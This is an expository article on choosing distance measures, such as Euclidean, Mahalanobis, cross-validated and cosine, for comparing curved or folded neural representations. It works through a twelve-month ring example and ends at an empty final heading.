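# Choosing distance measures for comparing curved or folded neural representations

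## Curved and folded representations, and what it means to compare them

Comparing neural representations means asking whether two systems respond to the same inputs in similar ways. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain area. Neuroscientists use these comparisons to judge how well a computer model matches the brain, and machine-learning researchers use them to find out whether networks with different designs or training develop similar internal organisation. Single neurons rarely correspond across systems, so many methods instead measure the distances between responses to different inputs within each system, then check whether the two sets of distances match. But neural activity often lies along a curve or a bent surface, where the distance between two points depends on whether one measures along it or straight through the surrounding space.

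### From activity to a cloud of points

A layer of an artificial neural network has D units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, when the network processes an input. The D activations form the activation vector for that input. We can picture this vector as a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, picture a brain area the same way, with firing rates in place of activations. N inputs give N points, and this cloud of points is the layer's representation of those inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods, write the representation as a matrix R with one row per input and one column per unit.

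Such clouds often have a shape. Grant, Nestler and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing*, work through a case from motor cortex, in which a monkey reaches from a central point to one of eight targets on a circle while electrodes record 80 neurons. Each reach becomes a point in an 80-dimensional space. On the axes of three arbitrary neurons, the points show no visible order. A simple model of such neurons predicts plenty of it, though. In the model, neuron i has a preferred direction θᵢ, and for reaches of a fixed length in direction θ it fires at the rate

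fᵢ(θ) = bᵢ + aᵢ [1 + cos(θ − θᵢ)],

where bᵢ is a background rate and aᵢ sets how strongly direction matters. Since cos(θ − θᵢ) = cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ, the activity of the whole population equals one fixed vector, plus cos θ times a second, plus sin θ times a third. However many neurons there are, the points trace a closed loop in a flat plane. Grant and colleagues simulated 100 of these neurons and got the ring.

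### Manifolds, and two kinds of geometry

The ring is a simple manifold, which is a set of points that looks flat close up. A short piece of a ring looks like a straight line, and a small patch of the Earth's surface looks like a plane. A figure of eight is not a manifold because its crossing looks like an X at any magnification. According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near manifolds of far fewer dimensions. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) therefore describe a network by how it warps such a manifold from input to hidden layer.

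A flat sheet of paper 30 centimetres long has a dot at the middle of each short edge. The dots are 30 centimetres apart, whether measured along the paper or in a straight line through the air. Rolling the sheet into a tube with a circumference of 31 centimetres makes the short edges nearly meet, so the dots are now only about 1 centimetre apart through the air. They are still 30 centimetres apart along the paper, because rolling does not stretch it.

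Intrinsic geometry consists of the distances and angles measured along the manifold. Bending without stretching does not change it, so the flat sheet and the tube have the same intrinsic geometry. Extrinsic geometry is how the manifold sits in activation space, measured by straight lines and inner products (the inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates). Rolling the sheet changes its extrinsic geometry a great deal. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use the Swiss roll, a sheet wound into a spiral, to show how much intrinsic and extrinsic comparisons can differ. All distances along the roll match those on a flat plane, but methods that compare positions in activation space give a large difference between the two. Dimension can also be intrinsic or extrinsic. A rolled sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two, since two numbers locate any point on it. It has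 what Grant and colleagues call an embedding dimension of three, since the smallest flat space that contains it has three dimensions.

Some curved surfaces can't be made by rolling up a flat one. Paper crumples when wrapped around a ball because a sphere differs intrinsically from a plane. Curves are simpler because one can pull any piece of string straight without stretching it. The only intrinsic facts about a curve are therefore the lengths along it and whether it closes into a loop.

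### Curves, folds and mergers

A manifold can curve without bringing distant points together. On a gently bent sheet, points that are far apart along the paper are still far apart in a straight line. A fold is a place where parts of a manifold that are far apart along it lie close together in activation space, like the two edges of the tube. Every point at a fold still has its own position. Tightening the tube to a circumference of exactly 30 centimetres makes the edges meet and puts the two dots at the same point, so position alone no longer distinguishes them. This is a merger, in which different inputs produce the same activation vector and the layer loses the difference between them.

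A unit that computes the absolute value of x produces a merger in one step. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Two of them and a sum are enough:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The layer of two ReLUs maps the inputs 3 and −3 to (3, 0) and (0, 3). It bends the number line into a right angle at zero but still maps each number to a different point. The next unit adds the two activations and outputs 3 for both inputs, so later layers that read only this unit cannot distinguish them. *A simple geometric proof for the benefit of depth in ReLU networks* (2021) uses the same example to make this point. If a second unit beside the adding unit outputs x/10, the inputs become (3, 0.3) and (3, −0.3). These points are close together but distinct, so the layer now folds the number line instead of merging the two inputs.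 Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the neural counterpart, in which the response curve of two neurons crosses itself and a third neuron can add a dimension that separates the stimuli at the crossing.

The literature does not use these words consistently. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) say that a network "folds" its input space when it maps different regions onto the same output, which is a merger in the terms above. For example, taking the absolute value of both coordinates lays the four quadrants of a plane on top of one another. Their paper also shows that a merger can be useful, because the later layers apply the same computation to every region mapped to the shared output. A deep network can therefore reuse one computation across a number of regions that grows exponentially with depth.

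### Two choices in every comparison

Suppose two networks have processed the same N inputs. We cannot compare them by subtracting one network's activation vectors from the other's, because the networks may have different numbers of units. Even if the numbers match, unit 7 in one network has no special link to unit 7 in the other.

A common way around this is to compute a distance or similarity between every pair of inputs within each representation. For N inputs, this gives an N × N table with entries Sᵢⱼ = s(Rᵢ, Rⱼ). Both networks' tables have the same size, whatever the number of units, and their rows refer to the same inputs. The tables can then be compared, for instance by correlating their entries. In describing representational similarity analysis, one of the oldest methods of this kind, Klabunde and colleagues call s the inner similarity function and the function that compares the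 tables the outer similarity function.

The inner choice, how to measure distance within each representation, determines whether the comparison accounts for folds. If the table lists the two edges of the tube as 1 centimetre apart, correlating its entries with those of another table will not recover the 30 centimetres of paper between them. The inner choice also determines which changes the comparison ignores. For example, rotating a cloud of points preserves all its straight-line distances, so a method that starts from those distances gives the same score before and after the rotation.

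Some methods build no table. Orthogonal Procrustes, for example, rotates or reflects one cloud until it lies as near as possible to the other, and reports the mismatch that is left:

min over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖,

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections. This does not fit the scheme of inner and outer functions neatly, but it makes both choices all the same. Rotations and reflections are the moves that preserve straight-line distances from a fixed origin, so by allowing only them the method commits itself to straight lines within each representation. The size of the leftover mismatch is its comparison across representations.

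### Three senses of "encodes"

Researchers who compare representations usually want to know what a network encodes, and they use the verb in at least three ways.

In the broadest sense, a layer encodes a quantity Y if some procedure, however complex, could recover Y from the activation vector Z. The usual measure is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing Z. Without noise, folding a representation loses none of this information, but merging different values of Y into the same activation vector permanently loses some of it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, invoke the data processing inequality, which implies that no deterministic map from one representation to another can create information that the first one lacks.

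But brain activity is noisy, and folds matter if two inputs must stay distinguishable when their activation vectors jitter. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated two neurons responding to 30 evenly spaced stimuli, and arranged the responses along a straight line, a curve or a fold of the same length. Total Fisher information, which reflects how well an observer can tell a stimulus from its close neighbours, was the same for all three shapes, at 30 under low noise and 6 under high noise. Mutual information fell as they folded the line, especially under high noise, because stimuli on opposite sides of the fold could be confused. A fold can therefore make dissimilar inputs harder to tell apart without affecting discrimination between similar ones.

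The strictest of the three standards asks for a linear readout, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, gives the answer. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, state the usual motive: whatever is linearly decodable from one layer or brain area is readily accessible to the next. Almudévar and Ortega turn this into a definition that covers other readers too. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and define the usable information as

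I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average prediction loss (cross-entropy) that any predictor in V can achieve using Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without Z. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z) equals the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, the difference can be low even when the mutual information is high.

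A network may not use the structure it encodes. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents the months in a circle, which seems suited to clock arithmetic. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows that the model computes "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition and converts the sum back to circular form only in its late layers.

### The worked example: three rings of months

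A small example that one can check by hand allows a fair test of each measure. Place the twelve months around a year at angles t = 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, with January at 0°. Three imaginary networks then represent them as follows:

- plain ring: (cos t, sin t)
- folded ring: (cos t, sin t, 2 cos 2t, 2 sin 2t)
- merged ring: (cos 2t, sin 2t)

| Month | t | Plain ring | Folded ring | Merged ring |
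|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| February | 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.87, 0.5, 1, 1.73) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| April | 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 1, −2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| July | 180° | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| August | 210° | (−0.87, −0.5) | (−0.87, −0.5, 1, 1.73) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| October | 270° | (0, −1) | (0, −1, −2, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The plain ring places the twelve months evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The folded ring keeps those two coordinates and adds two more that go round twice a year. The added pair takes the same value for any two months that are six months apart, so it increases the straight-line distance between all other pairs of months and leaves the distance between opposite months unchanged. Relative to the size of the whole ring, January now lies close to July. A small step in t is √(1 + 16) = √17 times as long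 as on the plain ring at every point of the year, so the folded ring is the plain ring stretched evenly and bent. The twelve months stay in the same order, and the ring's intrinsic geometry is the same apart from overall scale.

The merged ring has only six distinct points, because January coincides with July, February with August, and so on. Twelve equally likely months carry log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits of information and six equally likely points carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58, so merging loses exactly one bit, the one that distinguishes the two months in each pair.

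Even so, the merged ring does better than the plain ring on one kind of question, such as whether a month belongs to the pair January and July or to the pair April and October. On the merged ring, the first coordinate is 1 for one pair and −1 for the other, and the third coordinate of the folded ring also distinguishes them. No linear readout can separate the pairs on the plain ring, because they sit at the ends of perpendicular diameters. Since cos 2t = 2 cos² t − 1, a readout can separate them there only if it can square coordinates.

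The folded ring exaggerates one feature of a shape found in real models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that word embeddings, vectors learned from such counts, must then place the months on a closed loop with coordinates proportional to cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on, and they find that large language models match this prediction. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with the time between months, at a rate set by a constant σ, the nth pair of coordinates has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). The second pair's amplitude is then between half the first's and equal to it. With all the pairs included, their formula puts opposite months further apart than any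 others, so the loop is curved but not folded. The folded ring has a fold because its second pair is enlarged to twice the amplitude of the first.

The rings are also defined with a continuous angle, which a trained network may lack. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, where seven average activation vectors lie in a circle and the curve through them is interpolated. When they moved an early layer's activations along that curve at a steady pace, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Activations from natural text clustered at the seven days and left the arcs between them empty. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states than like a continuous ring. A distance measured along a trained network's manifold may therefore cross regions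 where its activations never occur.

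## Euclidean distance: what a straight line measures

A distance along a manifold depends on what lies between two points, which the data may not reveal. Euclidean distance depends on the two endpoints alone. For activation vectors x and y with n entries each, it is

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²],

which is Pythagoras's theorem with n axes instead of two.

### Distance and telling inputs apart

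Euclidean distance has a practical meaning when activity is noisy. Suppose an observer sees one noisy response and must decide which of two inputs caused it. The noise in every unit is independent and Gaussian, with the same standard deviation s for both inputs. The responses to each input then form a round cloud, and the observer does best by choosing the input whose cloud has the nearer centre. Errors occur only when noise along the line joining the centres carries a response past the midpoint. If the inputs are equally likely, the observer is right with probability

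Φ(d / 2s),

where d is the distance between the centres and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Accuracy is 69% when d equals s, 84% at 2s and 98% at 4s. Under this kind of noise, as Kriegeskorte and Wei point out, the mutual information between stimulus and response also rises steadily with Euclidean distance.

Real noise is seldom so even. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in one unit and 0.5 in another. Two inputs that differ by 2 in the first unit are twice as far apart as two inputs that differ by 1 in the second, yet they are harder to tell apart (69% accuracy against 84%). The remedy is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the noise independent and equally strong in every direction. Statisticians call the Euclidean distance after whitening the Mahalanobis distance:

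d_M(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Whitening works fully only if the noise is the same for every input. A neuron's spike count usually varies more when the neuron fires faster. Taking square roots first evens this out if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, but Kriegeskorte and Wei regard the general case as unresolved.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) show in *Representational models* that, under isotropic Gaussian noise, the straight-line distances between all pairs of inputs determine how well the best linear decoder can extract any feature. For a feature that splits the inputs into two equal groups, the available signal is proportional to the sum of squared distances, d², over pairs from opposite groups minus the sum over pairs from the same group. A linear readout can therefore separate January and July from April and October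 on the folded ring but not on the plain ring. On the plain ring, the four opposite-group pairs each have d² = 2 and the two same-group pairs each have d² = 4, so the signal is 8 − 8 = 0. On the folded ring, the opposite-group pairs each have d² = 18, so the signal is 72 − 8 = 64.

Distance can keep growing after accuracy has almost reached its maximum. At 6s the observer is already right 99.9% of the time, so doubling the distance barely improves accuracy. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, therefore suspect that differences among large distances reflect the quirks of an individual brain more than what a brain region computes. They propose setting every distance above an upper threshold to 1. They would also set every distance below a lower threshold to 0, because noise makes the smallest distances unreliable.

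For experimenters, though, Euclidean distance's lack of an upper limit can be an advantage. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), decoders distinguished finger movements with almost 100% accuracy, so the researchers added Mahalanobis distances, which also have no upper limit and could still show differences that accuracy no longer could.

### January's nearest neighbour

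Two points on a circle of radius r, separated by an angle D, have a squared distance of 2r²(1 − cos D). The folded ring combines a circle of radius 1 with one of radius 2 that the months go round twice, so adding the two squared distances gives

d² = 2(1 − cos D) + 8(1 − cos 2D).

For the plain ring, d² is just the first term, 2(1 − cos D), and for the merged ring it is 2(1 − cos 2D).

| Months apart | Plain ring | Folded ring | Merged ring |
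|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 2.07 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.61 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 3.87 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

On the folded ring, January's nearest neighbour is July. February and December come next, then June and August, and the furthest months are April and October. Trying to reconstruct the calendar by linking each month to its nearest neighbour would produce six separate pairs.

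The Euclidean distances correctly predict that January is about as likely to be confused with July as with February. With noise of standard deviation 1, an observer could tell January from July 84% of the time and January from February 85% of the time. The distances are misleading only if someone takes them as evidence of the order in which the ring passes through the months.

Straight-line distance is a safer estimate of distance along the manifold when it is short. For months one apart, the straight line is 2.07 and the path along the folded ring is 2.16. For months six apart, the straight line is 2.00 and the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the ring, is 12.95. Grant and colleagues found the same pattern in their motor-cortex data, where the two distances agreed closely between nearest neighbours and differed more as points grew further apart. But on a folded manifold,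 two points joined by a short straight line can still be far apart along the manifold, as January and July are.

### Noise lengthens every distance

The distances in the table come from exact coordinates, whereas an experimenter has only noisy estimates. Suppose that each measured vector equals the true one plus independent noise with standard deviation s in each of n dimensions. Each of the two vectors then adds ns² to the expected squared distance:

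expected d² = true d² + 2ns².

The noise terms do not cancel, because squaring makes them all positive. If the rings lie in a layer of 1,000 units and s is 0.1, noise adds 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 20 to each squared distance. The folded ring's true squared distances range from 4 to 18, but the measured ones range from 24 to 38. After taking square roots, the longest distance is only 1.26 times the shortest, down from 2.12 times. The distortion is worse for the merged ring, where January and July have a true distance of zero but an apparent distance of about 4.5, so the merger looks like a fold.

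Despite this noise, an observer who knew the true positions of the months would almost never confuse two of them, because even the closest two months on the folded ring are 20 times s apart. Only noise along the line between two months can make the observer confuse them, whereas the squared distance adds up noise from all 1,000 dimensions.

Adding the same bias to every squared distance would preserve the order of their averages, but noise often differs between conditions. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) warns that the bias then differs between pairs and can impose the structure of the experiment on the estimated distances. Suppose an experimenter averages four times as many trials for July as for any other month, which halves July's noise to 0.05. The bias for January and July falls from 20 to 1,000 × (0.01 + 0.0025) = 12.5. On the plain ring, the expected squared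 distance from January is then 16.5 to July and 20.3 to February, so July appears closer to January than February does, even though the ring has no fold.

The bias also affects measurements of how fast activity moves through activation space. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2026), a study of people using brain-machine interfaces, notes that random noise raises the apparent speed of neural activity even if the underlying activity is no faster.

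Cross-validation removes the bias by using two independent sets of measurements, A and B. Instead of multiplying a noisy difference by itself, one multiplies the difference from set A by the difference from set B:

d²_cv = (x_A − y_A) · (x_B − y_B).

Write δ for the true difference and η_A and η_B for the noise in the two measured differences. The product expands to

(δ + η_A) · (δ + η_B) = δ·δ + δ·η_A + δ·η_B + η_A·η_B.

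The last three terms average to zero because the noise has zero mean and is independent between the sets, which leaves only the true squared distance. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte extend this to several measurement runs by whitening the data, then comparing each run with the average of the others. They call the result the crossnobis estimator. Its expected value is zero when two conditions differ only by noise, so it can reveal a merger, whereas an ordinary distance is positive whenever there is noise. In the 1,000-unit example, cross-validated estimates of the squared distance from January to July would scatter around 0 on the merged ring and around 4 on the folded ring, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.7.

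Some estimates will be negative, although a true squared distance cannot be. The estimates also still scatter, so nearly equal distances remain hard to tell apart. On the folded ring, for example, the squared distances from January to July and from January to February differ by only 0.27. The method also requires noise that is independent between the two sets, because the multiplication does not remove a disturbance that affects both in the same way.

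This bias also affects artificial networks when researchers represent a concept by averaging activations over a sample of sentences, even though a network usually gives the same activations each time it processes the same input. If activations vary between sentences with standard deviation σ in each of n units, an average over m sentences has noise of standard deviation σ/√m in each unit, and the bias in the squared distance between two such averages is 2nσ²/m. Concepts with fewer example sentences will therefore seem further from everything else.

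### Codes in which distance levels off

Even when a manifold doesn't fold, large Euclidean distances can stop reflecting how much stimuli differ. Many neurons respond only to a small range of stimuli. A neuron in visual cortex, for example, may fire most for edges at one angle and less for others. Neuroscientists call the relation between stimulus and firing rate the neuron's tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that with narrow tuning, edges 30° apart may activate entirely different neurons. Edges 90° apart would also activate entirely different neurons, so both pairs would be equally far apart in activation space.

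Suppose a large population codes the time of year, and each neuron has a preferred date around which its response falls off as a Gaussian of width σ. Two dates separated by Δ then have a squared distance proportional to

1 − exp(−Δ²/4σ²).

With σ equal to a twentieth of a year, about 18 days, adjacent months are at 71% of the maximum distance, months two apart are at 97%, and all others are at 99.9% or more. January's nearest neighbours are still December and February, so nothing has folded. But the Euclidean distance between months three apart is almost the same as between months six apart.

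A curve whose distant parts are all about equally far apart must keep turning in new directions, because N equidistant points need N − 1 dimensions. Three such points form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculate how many dimensions such a curve needs. They define linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to capture a given share of the variance, usually 90 to 95%. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them.

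One family of codes that De and Chaudhuri study is translation-symmetric, meaning that every neuron has the same tuning curve, shifted to a different preferred value. Hippocampal place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, roughly fit this description. For Gaussian tuning to one circular variable, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 0.44/σ components, where σ is the tuning width as a fraction of the circle. The calendar code above would need about nine components, although a single number specifies the date.

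With D variables, the components correspond to points on a D-dimensional grid. Components further from the centre each explain less variance, but their number grows so fast with distance that together they explain most of it. The linear dimension therefore grows exponentially with D, and exceeds 600,000 for broad Gaussian tuning to eight variables.

In multiplicative codes, a neuron's response is the product of separate factors, such as its tuning to a stimulus and the effect of attention. The linear dimension again grows exponentially, roughly as 2^(DH), where H is the entropy, in bits, of the distribution of variance across one factor's components. A factor with two equally important components has H = 1, so ten such factors need about 1,000 components. This growth does not require narrow tuning, since De and Chaudhuri also found it in simulations of neurons with S-shaped tuning curves,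 which respond over a wide range.

These results come from mathematics and noise-free simulations, not from recordings. More neurons or more data would not reduce the linear dimension, because it is a property of the manifold. A researcher relying on PCA could find hundreds of dimensions and conclude that the activity has no simple structure, when a few variables drive all of it. The gap between the linear dimension and the number of variables is small when neurons are broadly tuned to one or two variables, as in cells that signal the direction of an animal's head.

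### A flat manifold in visual cortex?

High linear dimension can also mean that the intrinsic dimension is high. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, using recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse that saw 2,800 natural images. Their method counts how many pairs of points lie within each distance of one another, then finds the dimension of the flat, evenly spread cloud that best matches those counts. It gives 2.73 for a whole Swiss roll, whose intrinsic dimension is two, and 2.04 when applied to small neighbourhoods of the roll, which are nearly flat.

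Explaining 95% of the variance in the mouse data took about 1,200 principal components, but many contributed very little. The participation ratio, which gives less weight to minor components, was about 140. The local method's best estimates of intrinsic dimension were 215 and 189 in two recordings. Fadanni and colleagues summarise the result as a roughly linear manifold of about 150 dimensions. If this is right, straight-line distance is suitable for measuring it.

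The same method gave a very different result for artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. In networks trained on 20 simple cognitive tasks, the intrinsic dimension was mostly between two and four. One network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and its activity formed a curved cone with one coordinate for the angle and one for time. The local estimate of its dimension was 2.35, whereas a linear method gave 7.

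The evidence that the mouse's manifold is flat is weaker than the evidence that its linear dimension is high. To detect curvature, Fadanni and colleagues measure the distance from a neighbourhood's centre of mass to the nearest data point, then divide it by the average distance between nearest neighbours. On a curved surface the centre of mass lies off the surface, so the ratio is large, and they treat values above 2 as a sign of curvature. The mouse data gave values below 1. But a large set of equidistant points gives about 0.71, however curved the manifold through them is. A narrowly tuned code would therefore appear flat if the images were so different that distances had levelled off. Avoiding this takes many images. If each neuron responded over a tenth of the range of every variable, covering three variables at that spacing would take about 1,000 images, and covering five would take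 100,000.

In the same study, the mouse also saw stripes moving in 32 directions. Direction is a single circular variable, so if the average response changes smoothly with it, the responses must lie on a closed curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. The local method estimated a dimension of about 12 and detected no curvature. Leftover noise or the gaps between directions may explain these results, and either could also affect the natural-image estimate.

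### Finding out which case applies

Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, distinguish a population subspace, a flat approximation that a method such as PCA produces, from a neural manifold, whose shape researchers have to infer. Counting principal components cannot determine that shape. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) acknowledges that people's shared responses might lie on a curved manifold with fewer dimensions than its linear analysis detected.

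A low count is not decisive either. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, show that short recordings can make activity look simple. Cortical activity often stays correlated with itself for about a tenth of a second, so a one-second reach gives only about ten independent samples. After accounting for this limit, they found that a randomly connected network matched the dimension of recordings from primate motor cortex.

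The most direct test is to vary one known quantity in small steps and plot cross-validated distance against the size of the change. If the representation follows a straight line, distance rises in proportion to the change. In a narrowly tuned code, distance rises and then levels off, and at a fold it falls again. The steps must be small enough for neighbouring stimuli to activate overlapping sets of neurons; otherwise, distance will already have levelled off at the first step.

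For natural images, which have no single quantity to vary, researchers can fill in the gaps with intermediate images. If the manifold is curved and has few dimensions, the local estimate of intrinsic dimension should fall as neighbours get closer, provided noise is under control. If the manifold is flat with about 150 dimensions, the estimate should stay near 150. For experiments with adjustable tasks, De and Chaudhuri also suggest adding task variables one at a time to see whether the linear dimension grows very rapidly. They expect strongly curved manifolds to be more likely in sensory areas and the hippocampus than in motor cortex.

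## Cosine similarity: angles depend on the origin and on a few large dimensions

Suppose one image drives the same neurons as another, but twice as strongly. The two activity vectors may be far apart in a straight line, yet they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity compares only directions. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Rotating a whole representation about the origin, or rescaling it evenly, leaves every value unchanged.

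### Equal lengths give the same ranking as Euclidean distance

If both vectors have length r, their squared Euclidean distance is

d² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x · y = 2r²[1 − cos(x, y)],

so a higher cosine always means a shorter straight line. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proves this for r = 1 and notes that both measures then pick the same nearest neighbours.

Every point on the folded ring has length √5, and two months separated by an angle D have a cosine similarity of (cos D + 4 cos 2D)/5. January's similarity is 0.60 with July, 0.57 with February and −0.80 with April. Reconstructing the calendar from cosine similarity would therefore pair January with July, as it would with Euclidean distance.

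Converting the cosine to an angle does not give the distance along the ring. January and July are 53° apart, which corresponds to a path of length 2.07 on a sphere of radius √5. That path leaves the ring, and the route along the ring has length 12.95. Cosine can do better on other manifolds. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that cosine similarity may encode the length of the shortest path along a feature's manifold.

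### Moving the origin

Euclidean distances stay the same when every point moves by the same amount. Cosines do not, because they measure angles at the origin. Give the plain ring a third coordinate that equals 3 for every month. Each vector now has length √10, and the similarity of two months is

(9 + cos D)/10.

The cosine similarity between opposite months has risen from −1 to 0.8. Adjacent months score 0.99, so closer months still score higher, but someone who saw only the 0.8 might conclude that the network barely distinguishes January from July.

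An offset in the plane of the ring also changes the ranking. Adding (3, 0) to every month puts January at (4, 0) and July at (2, 0). Their cosine similarity is then exactly 1, higher than January's 0.99 with February, so January and July seem to have merged even though the ring has only moved.

Centring subtracts the mean vector of all the inputs, which undoes both shifts. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a shift moves the mean along with the points, so subtracting the mean cancels the shift. Centred kernel alignment applies a similar correction to kernel matrices.

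But the mean depends on which inputs the researcher includes. For January to June alone, the mean on the plain ring is (0.17, 0.62), not the ring's centre. After centring on that point, January and February have a similarity of 0.89, while March and April have a similarity of 0.21, although the months in each pair are 30° apart. With two inputs, their similarity after centring is always −1.

Centring also loses information when zero is a meaningful value. Suppose a population responds to stripes with a fixed pattern of firing rates scaled by the stripes' contrast. The responses to any two contrasts then have a cosine of 1, which correctly reflects their shared pattern. After centring, the responses to a contrast above the average and one below it have a cosine of −1. The mean can also be informative. If the extra coordinate of the shifted ring distinguished months from weekdays, subtracting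 each category's own mean would erase the distinction.

### Anisotropy

Language models often have a large offset of this kind. Their activation vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy and often measure it by the average cosine similarity of random pairs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages of 0.99 or more in some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports lower values for the last hidden states of different prompts, about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia.

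Proposed causes of anisotropy include the training objective, the way models learn rare words, and the attention mechanism. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review these explanations in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* and caution against treating anisotropy purely as a defect, since concentrating activity in a few directions may help a model generalise.

Cosine similarity can rank inputs correctly even when its average is high, as it does for the months on the shifted ring, where the average is about 0.9. A large coordinate does more damage if it varies between inputs. Suppose the third coordinate alternates between 3 and −3 from one month to the next. January then has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with July and −0.81 with February. Centring changes nothing, because the mean is already zero. The average cosine, the usual measure of anisotropy, is also close to zero, so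 it would not reveal the problem.

### A few dimensions that dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such dimensions in four early language models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They split each cosine into one term per dimension,

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, one dimension supplied 99.6%. In GPT-2's final layer, three dimensions supplied 97%.

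They then removed the dimension that contributed most and recomputed the cosines, to test whether it also determined which pairs looked similar. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. Euclidean distance had the same weakness. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the final layer of XLNet or GPT-2 barely changed the model's predictions. In all four models, the dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in a text, so the cosines largely reflected punctuation and position.

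Standardising, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, was the most successful remedy. It brought the cosines closer to people's ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. The final layers, which had seemed to represent meaning poorly, then did about as well as the middle ones. Centring alone was not enough for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions varied too much.

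More recent measurements suggest that variance is less concentrated in a few dimensions. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models.

Standardising can also change a representation's shape. On the folded ring, it halves the second pair of coordinates relative to the first, so the similarity becomes (cos D + cos 2D)/2.

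| Months apart | Folded ring | Folded ring, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.23 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

After standardising, July is no longer January's nearest neighbour, but the new values don't reflect how easily an observer would confuse the two months if every unit had equal noise. Whitening by the noise covariance avoids this problem because it divides by the noise instead of the spread of the signal.

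Another common remedy is to remove the directions with the most variance, but this changes the shape even more. Removing the top two turns the folded ring into the plain ring and deletes the coordinates that let a linear readout separate January and July from April and October.

### When rank-based measures do better

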